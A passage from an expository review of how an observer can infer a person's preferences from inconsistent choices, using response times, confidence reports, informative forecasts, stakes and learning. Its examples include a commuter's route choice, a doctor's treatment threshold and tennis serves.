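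The inference also applies only to uncertainty that she can resolve by thinking. She can't work out in the driveway which route the freight train is blocking, so she should pick a route at once. She should do the same if she already knows that the routes are equally good. The assistant should therefore expect quick, evenly split choices in balanced ignorance as well as in indifference. Long deliberation is more informative, but its meaning depends on how much she expected the options to differ. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that people should think longer about two houses than about two lunches with the same difference in utility, because houses usually differ by more.

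### Revealing a preference without a model of the noise

The drift-diffusion model assumes a particular kind of noise. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ask what an observer can learn from response times without assuming any particular distribution of noise. They assume only that people decide faster when the options seem further apart in value at that moment.

Let p be the share of mornings on which the commuter takes A. Let F_A(t) be the share of her A choices that take at most t seconds, and F_B(t) the same for B. Their criterion is that she likes A at least as much as B if

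p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t) for every t.

In words, for every time limit, she has chosen A within that limit on at least as many mornings as B. If she has chosen A on more mornings than B for at least one limit, she strictly prefers A.

To see why this works, let v be the amount by which A seems better to her on a given morning, with negative values when B seems better. The observer wants to know whether v is positive on average. Because larger gaps produce faster decisions, every time limit corresponds to some size of gap k. She chooses A within the limit when v is above k, and B when v is below −k. If A is ahead at every time limit, then gaps of any given size or more favour A at least as often as B. The average of v can be written as

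∫ [P(v > k) − P(v < −k)] dk,

with k running from zero to infinity, so it can't be negative. The observer never has to know how many seconds go with which gap.

The criterion guards against the skewed errors in the earlier example, where B was the better route but seemed one minute worse than A on seven mornings in ten and four minutes better on the other three. Suppose she takes twenty seconds to choose when the gap seems to be one minute, and five seconds when it seems to be four. Within five seconds, she has chosen B on 30 percent of mornings and A on none. The criterion is therefore not met for A, and the observer draws no conclusion instead of wrongly concluding that A is better. But the criterion can't establish that B is better, because it can't be met for the option that a person chooses less often.

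This caution has little downside if the usual models are right. The criterion always recovers the true preference when the data come from a model with symmetric noise, such as softmax, or from a drift-diffusion model with a constant or falling boundary. Random delays unrelated to the options, such as a slow key press, generally don't prevent this either.

The criterion's one substantive assumption is hard to test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that any combination of choices and response times for a single pair of options fits some model in their class, so data on that pair can never show that the assumption is false. Yet habit could easily violate it. Someone who finds two routes equally good but usually takes A out of habit will probably tap A quickly and B only after a pause. Applying the criterion would then lead to the wrong conclusion that they strictly prefer A. Alós-Ferrer and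 colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies can affect response times independently of utility.

They also define a revealed indifference, which requires an even split and identical response times for both options. A seven-to-three split cannot meet this condition. But a commuter's choices could meet it on the freight train mornings if her hints about both routes were equally good. The two routes would be equally good on average over the year, but on any given morning one would still be twenty minutes faster.

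A more important limitation for the assistant is that the criterion shows which option is preferred but not by how much. It favours A whether A is better by 51 seconds or by twenty minutes.

To compare sizes, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add a third option and assume symmetric noise. Suppose the commuter chooses A over route C 80 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time. For each pair, the observer divides the smaller share by the larger, which gives 20/80 = 25 percent and 30/70 = 43 percent. The observer then finds the time within which the commuter made the fastest 25 percent of her choices of A over C, and the fastest 43 percent of her choices of B over C. If these times are three seconds for A and six for B, her preference for A over C is stronger than her preference for B over C, so she prefers A to B. The observer can infer this without seeing her choose between A and B.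 Comparing average times would not work, because the right percentile depends on how often she chose each option.

Inferring the strength of a preference from response time assumes that people take equally long to choose whenever the difference in value is the same. But people can choose quickly when one option is obviously better, even if only slightly, as with guaranteed payments of 98 and 103. If they do, the method will overestimate the difference in value.

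### Response times in reward learning

Methods that learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs usually ignore how long each choice took. This loses the most information when preferences are strong. With b = 4.24 and α² = 1, a drift of 1 already leads to the better option more than 99.9 percent of the time, so choices alone barely distinguish it from a drift of 2. But the mean response time falls from 4.2 to 2.1 when the drift rises from 1 to 2. Near a tie, choices are more informative than response times. Reducing the drift from 0.1 to zero raises the mean time only from 17 to 18, but lowers the share of A choices from 70 to 50 percent.

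Echenique and colleagues use both kinds of data by fitting a function g that predicts the ratio of average choice to average time. For a choice z, scored as +1 or −1, that took time t, they minimise the average of

(t/2) × g² − z × g.

For a single pair, the best g is the average of z divided by the average of t, which equals δ/b in the drift-diffusion model, as shown above. For many pairs, g can be a weighted sum of the differences between the options in attributes such as minutes, tolls and miles, and the weights describe the person's preferences. The ratio stays the same even if her tally starts each decision at a random point around zero, so the observer doesn't need to know how her starting points vary. Without response times, fitting the drift-diffusion model reduces to fitting softmax.

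They tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Amasino and colleagues, in which 100 people chose between a smaller sum now and ten dollars later. They fitted each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so.

| Model | Choices predicted wrongly |
|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion, choices and response times | 6.3% |
| Drift-diffusion, choices only | 7.5% |
| Race model, choices and response times | 12.2% |

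In the race model, evidence for each option builds up separately, and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen. Adding response times to the drift-diffusion model prevented about one wrong prediction in 80, a modest gain from data that take almost no effort to collect. Adding them also made almost 90 percent of the people look more patient. The choice of data can therefore change conclusions about what people want even when it barely changes the predictions.

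The same model predicted response times less well than it first appears. About 95 percent of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, but no more than about 83 percent should have if the drift-diffusion model were exactly right. The fitted model apparently predicts more variation in people's response times than there is.

Echenique and colleagues also describe two studies that use response times. Chiong and colleagues analyzed an online advertising company's data and found that including response times led to systematically different estimates from those of a standard softmax model. Sawarni and colleagues estimate the same ratio of choice to time with a different loss function.

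Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, took a different approach in an experiment with 30 people who compared mobile phone contracts. They recorded each choice, how long it took and how long the person looked at each feature of the contracts. One version of their model treats the response time as a draw from an exponential distribution with rate

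exp(c₁ × |U(a) − U(b)| + c₂),

where U is the value of a contract, c₁ is how strongly the person speeds up when the values differ, and c₂ is her general pace. Including c₂ keeps the observer from mistaking a slow person for an undecided one. Jiang and colleagues report that models with the additional data agreed better with people's actual preferences.

The model also treats choice and response time as independent given the options' values. That holds in a drift-diffusion model with a constant boundary, but if the boundary falls over time, slow choices are wrong more often and should count for less. The response times also include time spent reading, so two contracts with complicated terms could look closer in value than they are.

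### What a confidence report measures

The assistant could also ask the commuter how sure she is. Economists call people's doubts about their own decisions cognitive uncertainty, a term that Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber introduced. They asked people how certain they were that the value of a lottery lay within some interval, as Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*. People with more doubt gave answers closer to an intermediate default in tasks about risk, beliefs and forecasts. Enke and colleagues later found a similar pattern in more than 30 experiments.

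Uncertainty can look like indifference when people who are unsure give middling answers. A commuter may care a lot about time but be unsure how much a minute is worth to her, so she names a middling sum to avoid either a ten-minute or a twenty-minute delay. An observer who sees that she will pay hardly more to avoid the longer delay might wrongly conclude that she cares little about time.

As Chambers and colleagues note, Enke and Graeber's concept covers imperfect perception, doubts about one's own preferences and difficulty with calculation. A traffic report would help with only some of these. The commuter can know every travel time and still report low confidence if she is unsure whether she values scenery more than speed.

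A person's reported confidence also depends on what they take the question to mean. In *A Unifying Normative Framework of Decision Confidence*, Johnson, Buice and Khalvati imagine someone who has to say whether a pattern tilts left or right. She thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it tilts right, but she answers "left" because a correct "left" pays ten times as much. She is 30 percent confident that the pattern tilts left, but presumably more than 50 percent confident that "left" was the better decision, since she made it.

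In their model, confidence in a decision is proportional to exp(expected reward). For two options, this is again the softmax rule with expected rewards as the values. The expected rewards are equal both when the routes are equally good and when the commuter is in balanced ignorance, so she would report 50 percent confidence in her decision in either case.

Chambers and colleagues define confidence differently, as the probability that the chosen option will turn out to be at least as good as the other. Ties count as correct, so someone who knows that the routes are equally good is 100 percent confident, and someone who thinks each route is equally likely to be the better one is 50 percent confident. To measure this, the assistant could ask, "How likely is it that the other route would have been better?", and an indifferent commuter should answer zero.

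Even an honest answer to that question doesn't show how much she could gain from advice, because the gain is the chance of a mistake times the average loss from one. In the table, the long shot is a route that takes her one minute longer on 95 mornings in 100 and saves her forty minutes on the other five. She takes it because it saves her about a minute on average.

| Account | Confidence | Loss when wrong (minutes) | Gain from knowing the truth (minutes) |
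|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | 100% | none | 0 |
| Balanced ignorance, gap of 20 minutes | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| Private signal, 70% accurate, gap of 20 minutes | 70% | 20 | 6 |
| Private signal, 70% accurate, gap of 1 minute | 70% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Long shot | 5% | 1 | 0.95 |

The commuter is least confident about the long shot, but she could gain less than a minute there. The two private signals give the same confidence, but a report is worth twenty times as much with the larger gap. The assistant should therefore also ask how much she would lose if she were wrong.

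Chambers and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. They compare three measures: how random a person's choices are, how confident she is, and how well she understands the problem, defined as her expected utility given her information. An observer who knows that one situation ranks above another on two of the measures cannot be certain how they rank on the third.

In one of their examples, one option pays 1 for certain and the other pays 100 with a probability of 2 percent and otherwise nothing. A person who doesn't know which is which can only guess, so she expects 1.5 and is 50 percent confident that she chose the option that pays more. If she learns which is which, she takes the risky option because it pays 2 on average. She is then better off, although her confidence falls to 2 percent.

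Better information can also make choices more random. Suppose the commuter takes A on 95 percent of the mornings when A is the clear route, but takes B on only 10 percent of the mornings when B is. Then she learns to listen for the bell at the level crossing, and the 10 percent rises to 40. Her choices on those mornings used to split 90–10 in favor of A and now split 60–40. An observer who took inconsistency as a sign of ignorance would conclude that she knows less than before, although she now picks the clear route more often and has good reason to be more confident in either choice.

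The measures do agree under some conditions. If the only change is that a person's information leads her to the right choice more often in some situations, her expected utility and average confidence both rise. If she was already right at least half the time in every situation, her choices also become less random within each one. Rational inattention with softmax choices, as in Matějka and McKay's model, meets these conditions when the options look alike beforehand. The bell example violates the condition of being right at least half the time, because the person was right on only 10 percent of the mornings when B was clear.

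Confidence also measures understanding in tasks that pay the same for every correct answer, as many perception experiments do. Because every mistake in these experiments loses the same amount, their results may not carry over to route choice, where a mistake can waste a few seconds or twenty minutes.

For choices with unequal stakes, Chambers and colleagues suggest asking how much a person would have to receive to switch to the other option. If she can answer in units of utility, this amount tracks her understanding. For the commuter with the 70 percent signal and the twenty-minute gap, the amount is eight minutes, the same as the bonus at which she would switch routes. Like the bonus, it doesn't show how much she has left to learn.

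All of this assumes that people understand the question and answer truthfully. Chambers and colleagues cite Bernheim and colleagues on how people misinterpret questions about confidence, and Pęski and Stewart's theoretical result that payments that reward honest answers are difficult to design. Chambers and colleagues also assume that people know how good their own information is. A commuter who wrongly believes that both routes always take forty minutes will tap one immediately and say there is no chance the other would have been better.

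## Decisions made with limited, false or changing information

Giving the commuter accurate travel times can expose a false belief, which response times and confidence reports cannot do. If her choices vary because of uncertainty or a false belief, she should settle on the better route once she has reliable information. If the routes really are equally good for her, she should keep taking both.

### A traffic report as a test

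Suppose the assistant shows her an accurate forecast for both routes every morning, and she trusts it. In the uncertainty account, route A is twenty minutes faster and she has been following a hunch that is right 70 percent of the time, so with the forecast she takes A every day. In the habit account, the forecast is forty minutes for each route, and she still takes A on seven days in ten. She would then have only a 3 percent chance of taking A ten days in a row, so two working weeks are usually enough to tell the accounts apart.

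The assistant has to compare the commuter's choices with the forecast, not just count them. On the freight train mornings, a commuter whose hunch about which route is clear is right 70 percent of the time takes each route half the time. With a forecast, she still takes each route half the time, but she always takes the clear one, and her average trip is six minutes shorter.

Unlike the small bonus, the test also shows how much she had to learn, because the assistant can compare her travel times before and after.

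However, her choices can become consistent even if she has no preference. If she finds the routes equally good, she has no reason to resist a suggestion and may take whichever route the message lists first. The assistant could check for this by randomizing the order on mornings when the forecasts are the same. If her choices follow the order, she is treating the message as advice.

Information can also change what she wants. A report of a crash on route A may make her nervous about that road for weeks. A screen that shows only travel times may make her care more about time and less about scenery. In both cases her choices would become consistent, but they would reflect a preference she didn't have before.

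If her choices stay mixed after she reads the forecast, that is ambiguous too. She may sometimes miss the turning, whether or not she has read the forecast. Her tastes may change from day to day, or she may still be uncertain about something the forecast leaves out, such as parking or how much she values a quiet drive. She may also not believe the forecast.

An observer can also look at how choices change when information gets harder to acquire. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) does this with data that Dube and colleagues collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people earn money for short tasks such as transcribing conversations. In the model, workers are unsure at first how well a job will suit them. A worker who already knew that the jobs were equally good would have no use for more information, so the difficulty of getting it shouldn't affect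 her choices.

### Raising the stakes

The assistant can also look at what she does when the choice matters more. Suppose that on some mornings she has an early meeting, and each minute counts double. If she is exactly indifferent, this won't change how often she picks each route, because doubling a difference of zero leaves it at zero. But if route A is better by 0.85 minutes and she follows the softmax rule with β = 1, doubling the difference squares her odds of choosing A, which were seven to three, and her share of A trips rises from 70 to about 84 percent.

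The same increase can occur when people give up some utility to get information before they choose, as in Matějka and McKay's model, because higher stakes make it worth looking more carefully. If the routes look alike to her beforehand and λ, the utility given up per unit of information, is 1, the model gives the same numbers as softmax. If she instead relies on a hunch of fixed accuracy that takes no effort, higher stakes don't change her choices, because she already follows the hunch every morning and can't improve it.

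The table shows how often she would take route A under four accounts. As before, she doesn't learn from past trips.

| Account | Usual stakes | Doubled stakes | Usual stakes, accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes, habit breaks the tie | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Private signal, 70% accurate, A faster by 20 minutes | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Near-indifference with slips, A better by 0.85 minutes | 70% | 84% | 70% |
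| Costly attention, A better by 0.85 minutes | 70% | 84% | 100% |

Together, the two tests separate all four accounts, though neither does alone. A commuter whose tastes vary from day to day would look like the one who slips if the early meeting doubles the average difference between the routes but not the daily variation. The early meeting is also an imperfect experiment because it may change her mood and departure time as well as the value of a minute.

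Matějka and McKay measure the cost of information by entropy and predict that people choose more precisely when the payoffs are scaled up. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) makes the same prediction using Fisher information, so the prediction doesn't depend on measuring the cost by entropy.

In practice, larger rewards can improve accuracy only slightly. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) had people judge whether 49 or 51 of the balls on a screen were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get the answer right. Correct answers earned points that raised the chance of winning a prize, and one experiment had four levels of reward. According to *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025), which reanalyses the data, people were right 67 percent of the time when a correct answer was worth 5 points and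 71 percent of the time when it was worth 40.

Accuracy differed across the four reward levels by more than chance would explain, so people adjusted their attention. But with entropy costs and two answers that are equally likely beforehand, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer should be proportional to the reward. An eightfold increase in the reward should therefore have raised accuracy from 67 percent to more than 99. Dean and Neligh also conclude that entropy costs don't fit the data and that a more flexible cost function fits better. Pooling the data may partly explain why accuracy rose less than predicted, because a group in which some people always count and the others always guess would be equally accurate at every reward level.

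*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* also covers the dots and angles tasks from an earlier study by Dewan and Neligh. The stakes made a large difference in the dots task. In the worst case, people earned only 67 percent of what they would have earned at the same stakes if they had paid as much attention as they did at other stakes. In the angles task, the stakes had no detectable effect on accuracy.

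People in the angles task presumably cared about the money. Their data fit some theories in which people have a fixed capacity for attention and use all of it whatever the reward. So if the commuter doesn't respond to higher stakes, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she is indifferent, because she may already be doing as well as she can with the information she has.

### What a doctor's decisions reveal

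In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show that uncertainty can also help the observer, provided that the observer knows how likely each outcome is. Their main example is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. She sees each patient's records and test results, which imply a probability q that the patient is ill. A false alarm has a loss of c, and a missed case has a loss of 1 − c.

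Treating the patient is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × c. Not treating has an expected cost of q × (1 − c). She should therefore treat when

(1 − q) × c ≤ q × (1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c.

If a doctor treats everyone whose probability of illness is at least 20 percent, then c, the loss from a false alarm, is 0.2. The loss from a missed case is 0.8, so a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

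The two costs add up to one only because of the choice of scale. Let h be the extra cost of treating a healthy patient compared with not treating, and let s be the extra cost of not treating a sick patient compared with treating. The threshold is then c = h/(h + s). If every treatment costs 2 and an untreated heart attack costs 10, then h = 2 and s = 10 − 2 = 8, so c is again 0.2. The treatment decisions reveal only the ratio of h to s, not the size of either.

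To find c, the observer calculates q for every patient and looks for the point where the doctor starts to treat. If she treats a patient at 21 percent and not one at 18 percent, c lies between the two. How many patients this takes depends on how many are close to the threshold. Suppose that a share of at least p_c × ε of all patients lies within ε above c, and at least the same share within ε below it. Then the observer will estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after seeing

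m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

patients. The formula comes from requiring at least one patient in each of the two strips next to the threshold. The chance that all m patients miss a given strip is at most exp(−m × p_c × ε), and doubling this covers both strips.

If the probabilities of illness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1 and the observer needs 74 patients to find c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If patients near the threshold are ten times rarer, the number rises to 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

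The method fails completely without uncertainty. If tests always show who is having a heart attack, the doctor treats all the sick patients and none of the healthy ones, whatever c is. A doctor who thinks a missed case is a hundred times worse than a false alarm makes the same decisions as one who thinks it is half as bad. Laidlaw and Russell prove that for any way of estimating c and any margin below 0.25, there is some true value of c for which the estimate is off by at least that margin at least half the time, however many patients the observer sees.

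At the threshold, the doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. With c = 0.2 and a patient whose probability of a heart attack is exactly 20 percent, treating has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and not treating has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. She might reasonably treat one such patient and not the next. An observer would be badly wrong to conclude that she didn't care what happened to them, because it matters greatly whether a patient is having a heart attack, and she is indifferent between the acts only because she doesn't know.

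This is balanced ignorance again, and more information is worth most here. A perfect test would save 0.16 for the patient at 20 percent, but only 0.04 for a patient at 5 percent, whom the doctor would otherwise leave untreated, and 0.08 for one at 60 percent, whom she would otherwise treat. If a hospital could run only a few extra tests, it should use them on patients for whom the doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating.

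### When the doctor does not use everything she knows

Laidlaw and Russell also consider doctors who make systematic mistakes. In the first case, the observer knows what information the doctor ignores. Suppose a rushed emergency room doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. The observer can calculate the probability of illness from those two measurements and look for a threshold in that probability. The same formula for the number of patients applies, as long as raising c never turns a decision not to treat into a decision to treat.

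An observer who is wrong about which information a doctor used can misjudge her preferences. Suppose that a patient's blood pressure and heart rate suggest a 10 percent chance of a heart attack, but the heart tracing raises it to 60 percent. A doctor with c = 0.2 who ignores the tracing won't treat this patient. An observer who thinks she read it will conclude that her c is above 0.6, meaning that she considers a false alarm at least one and a half times as bad as a missed case.

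In the second case, the observer doesn't know which measurements she ignores and has to work that out from the same decisions. This requires the further assumption that, as c changes, the gap between her decisions and those of a doctor who uses other measurements doesn't grow too fast. The number of patients needed can also grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so an estimate five times as precise can take 25 times as many patients instead of five times as many. If she relies on only a few measurements, the number of patients needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of measurements available.

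These results depend on what the observer knows about the doctor's beliefs. A doctor with c = 0.4 who thinks every risk is twice as high as it is will treat patients from 20 percent upwards, just like an accurate doctor with c = 0.2. The observer can't tell the two apart from their decisions. The doctor may also notice something that isn't in the records, such as how pale a patient looks. She would then treat some patients whose records suggest a 15 percent risk and send home others at 25 percent, and the observer would no longer find a sharp threshold. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that observers rarely know the true probabilities in practice, and that people may not minimise expected cost.

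### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Evans and colleagues infer a person's beliefs, preferences and biases together from a few walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. The walker follows the softmax rule, and she values a reward that is d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. The observer has to infer how much she likes each place, which places she thinks are open, how noisy her choices are, how large k is and whether she foresees her own temptations.

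This way of discounting can make her change her mind on the way. Suppose k = 1, and on arrival the café is worth 10 to her and a donut is worth 6. From her starting point, the donut shop is three steps away and the café is five. The discounted value of the donut is 6/4 = 1.5 and that of the café is 10/6 ≈ 1.7, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the café, still two steps away, only 10/3 ≈ 3.3. A "naive" walker doesn't expect this change and ends up eating a donut, while a "sophisticated" one does and may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

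Evans and colleagues' program weights many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases by how well each predicts the walk. It starts by treating all values within fixed limits as equally likely.

In one example, the walker takes the long way round and eats at the vegetarian café. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop on that route was closed. If the observer assumes she was confident the shop was open, a strong liking for noodles best explains the walk. But if she knew it was closed, the observer can't tell from the walk whether she likes noodles. The observer has to infer her belief and her preference together, and one walk isn't enough to determine both. If a notice at her starting point said the noodle shop was closed and she still took the long route, she couldn't have been heading for noodles.

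In another example, she eats at the donut chain on two walks and at the café on one. Evans and colleagues' model still gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. This result depends on the assumption that people can be tempted, not on false beliefs. She took the long route to the café, as a sophisticated walker who preferred it would, so the two donut meals could be lapses. Under a model without temptation, the same choices imply that she prefers donuts and that the café visit was noise.

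A probability of 0.59 is not much better than even odds, and it would be higher if the observer had initially thought very noisy choices were less likely. An assistant shouldn't start hiding the donut shops on this evidence.

Evans and colleagues also asked people to interpret the walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had gone straight to the café twice before. They found temptation, or avoiding it, the most plausible explanation of her later walks. In the second, 71 people got no such background and wrote their own explanations. Many of these involved false beliefs. For example, the walker might have been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The three most common kinds of explanation also had the highest ratings in the model.

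In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two donut meals and the café visit, and 54 percent of them thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as a majority that agrees with the model, but with so few people it is indistinguishable from an even split. The result does suggest that people don't simply count choices, since nearly everyone should then have said donuts.

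The walker was not real, so the experiments could not check the model's inferences against her actual preferences. They show only that the model interprets behaviour somewhat as people do, and people may share its mistakes. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs standards other than human judgment. The conclusions also depend on which biases are on the list. If the walker likes long walks and the list leaves that out, the observer will look for a temptation she was avoiding, even though there was none.

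### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

If an observer knows what someone wants in some tasks, that person's mistakes in those tasks reveal what she believes. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use this to study people who are wrong about how their actions affect the world, such as a driver who underestimates how far a car will skid on ice. They assume that such a person acts almost optimally given her beliefs, with softmax noise. They estimate the beliefs that best explain her actions in tasks with known goals, then use those beliefs to infer what she wants in other tasks.

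For the commuter, the known tasks could be mornings when she says she has to reach the office as fast as possible. If she usually takes route B on those mornings even though A is faster, she presumably thinks B is faster. The assistant can then account for this belief on ordinary mornings, instead of concluding that she likes route B for its own sake.

One known task is not enough to infer her beliefs about the roads. If the observer only sees her trying to reach the office, a belief that every road leads straight there could explain any turn. Trips to several known destinations rule out this explanation, because the same beliefs have to explain all of them. Reddy and colleagues also try a second restriction, which assumes she expects an action to lead only to places she could actually reach in one move.

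They first tested the method on simulated users who moved around a grid of 49 squares with the wrong idea of what each button did. A user might press "left" and move down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that users know what the buttons do, failed to recover what they wanted, but it succeeded once it used the estimated beliefs. A method that tried to learn the goals and the beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from behavior with known goals. This suggests that most of the improvement in these simulations came from knowing the goals.

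Reddy and colleagues then had twelve people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The landing site could be in any of nine places, which gave the researchers nine tasks with known goals. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. A slower version of the game's physics best explained their actions.

The researchers used this estimate to help the players. When a player pressed a key, the program worked out what she expected to happen and took the action that came closest to producing it in the real game. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

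It is less clear whether the method found the players' real beliefs. Assistance also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30 percent, and a slower spacecraft is easier to land whatever the player believes. Someone who understands the physics but can't press the keys fast enough would also play as if she thought the game was slower. Reddy and colleagues assume that mistakes come mainly from false beliefs, so their method would count slow key presses as a false belief. The difference may not matter much for helping the player land, but it would matter to a teacher deciding whether to explain gravity or suggest more practice.

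### Why tennis players vary their serves

Professional tennis is a setting outside the laboratory where the goal is known, since players presumably want to win. They also have a good reason to choose inconsistently, because a player who always serves to the same side is easy to anticipate. Good players therefore serve sometimes to the receiver's left, sometimes to the right and sometimes at the body.

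Game theory predicts that the server will be indifferent among the three directions. If serves to the left won more often, he would serve there more, and the receiver would prepare for it until the advantage disappeared. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, every direction the server uses gives him the same chance of winning. Walker and Wooders (2001) found that serves to the left and right won equally often at the highest level. A later study by Gauriot, Page and Wooders, with nearly 500,000 serves, confirmed this result.

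Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, disagree. They include serves to the body and let each serve depend on the score and on the direction of earlier serves, an effect they call muscle memory. In nine of ten pairings of server and receiver among top players such as Federer, Nadal and Djokovic, they reject the hypothesis that all three directions give the same chance of winning the point. They calculate that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to about 92 percent by choosing better directions, at least until Djokovic noticed and adapted.

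Because the goal is known, Anderson and colleagues can estimate what each player would have to believe about his chances of success for his actual serves to be close to optimal. They then compare these beliefs with his real chances. One version of their model assumes that servers plan for the whole service game. It can explain Nadal's serves to Federer only if Nadal expects to win 64 percent of his service games, when he actually wins 79 percent. Versions in which servers think only about the current point or serve usually fit better. Anderson and colleagues conclude that most of the lost games come from wrong beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses rather than from an inability to choose well given those beliefs.

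Choices normally can't reveal beliefs and rewards at once, as counting the unknowns in the commuter's petrol stops showed. Rawat and Rust give two reasons why the tennis study can recover beliefs. First, the reward is known, since the server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Second, the study restricts what servers can believe by using only 32 parameters to describe the chances of success for all three directions in more than 300 situations.

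The model fits the data with very little random noise, and with so little noise a server will vary his serves only if he believes the directions are about equally good. So if the model is right, he is nearly indifferent among them because his beliefs about them are mistaken. His choices would look like those of a player in equilibrium, who has nothing to gain from knowing more, but a coach with good statistics could help him win more games.

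The result is open to doubt. When Anderson and colleagues leave muscle memory out of the model, they reject equal chances in only two of the ten pairings. Yet in eight of the ten they find no significant effect of earlier serves on the chance of success. They suggest that receivers cancel out the effect by adjusting their position, which is possible but makes the key assumption hard to check.

A reviewer also objected that players know things about their own health and stamina that the data don't contain. Anderson and colleagues reply that their improved strategies use only public information and still win more often on average. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that servers could do better, but a weaker one of the estimated beliefs, because a server who avoids one side on days when his shoulder hurts may look as if he misjudges his chances there. So might a server who enjoys long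 rallies and is willing to lose a few points for them.

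## Choices that change as the decision-maker learns

Even without a traffic report, the commuter can learn from her own trips. If she switches routes because she is unsure which is best, she should switch less as she gains experience, but if the routes are equally good, she may keep switching. An assistant that sees only which route she takes could therefore watch whether she switches less over time.

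A trend towards consistency is weak evidence, though. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants became more consistent without any feedback. With feedback, how her choices change depends on both how she learns and how good the routes are.

### Three ways to learn about two routes

Suppose she cares only about arriving on time. Route A gets her there on time on 85 percent of mornings and route B on 65 percent, but she doesn't know either figure and sees only the result of the route she takes. Researchers call this a two-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Now suppose instead that both routes are on time on 75 percent of mornings.

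One way to learn is Thompson sampling, in which she takes each route with the probability she currently assigns to it being the better one. After 50 trips on each route, typical results would make her about 99 percent sure that the 85 percent route is better, so she would take it almost every day. If the routes are equally good, any difference in their records is due to luck. Her probability that A is better could then be almost anything, and it keeps changing as the records change, so she keeps using both.

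This predicted pattern takes a long time to appear when the difference between the routes is small. If A were better by 2 percentage points instead of 20, she would need about a hundred times as much experience to be equally sure, or more than 5,000 trips on each route.

A less patient commuter tries A on the first day and B on the second, then always takes the route with the better record so far, staying with her current route if the records are tied. If her first trip on A is late, A's record stays at zero and she never takes it again. When A is the better route, this has a 15 percent chance of happening and makes her late about 40 extra times over 200 working days. When the routes are equal, the chance is 25 percent. If A is on time on the first day and B is late on the second, she takes A from then on, which has a 30 percent chance of happening when A is better and 19 percent when the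 routes are equal. So an observer who sees her settle on one route learns little about whether the other is worse, equally good or better.

A third commuter follows a rule known as win-stay-lose-shift: she stays with a route after an on-time trip and switches after a late one. If A is better, she leaves A after 15 percent of her trips on it and leaves B after 35 percent. In the long run she takes A on 0.35/(0.15 + 0.35) = 70 percent of mornings. She continues to split her trips this way even though A is clearly better and she gets feedback every day.

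| How she learns | A on time 85%, B 65% | Both on time 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Almost always A in the end | Keeps using both |
| Better record so far | May settle on A or on B | May settle on A or on B |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | A on 70% of mornings | A on 50% of mornings |

### Commuters who stopped looking too soon

Real commuters seem to settle on a route too early. In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel card records to follow 18,113 regular morning commuters before and after the strike. Beforehand, the commuters made their usual journey about 84 percent of the time.

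The most informative group is the 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. A week after service resumed, those who had left their usual route during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to be making a different journey. Larcom and colleagues infer that some people had failed to find their best route and discovered a better one only because the strike forced them to look.

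The 5.4 points may partly reflect differences between people who change route during a strike and people who don't. When Larcom and colleagues instead compared people whose usual station closed with people whose station stayed open, the difference was 2.6 points. That comparison is less affected by this problem because commuters couldn't choose which stations closed, but it misses people who had to change route because a connecting station closed.

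Indifference could also explain some of the switching. Someone who finds two routes equally good has no reason to go back to the old one after a strike pushes her onto the new one. But the effect was stronger in areas where the Tube map distorts distances more. A misleading map should matter to people who don't know which route is best, but there is no obvious reason for it to matter to people who are indifferent.

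### Exploring while there is time to use the results

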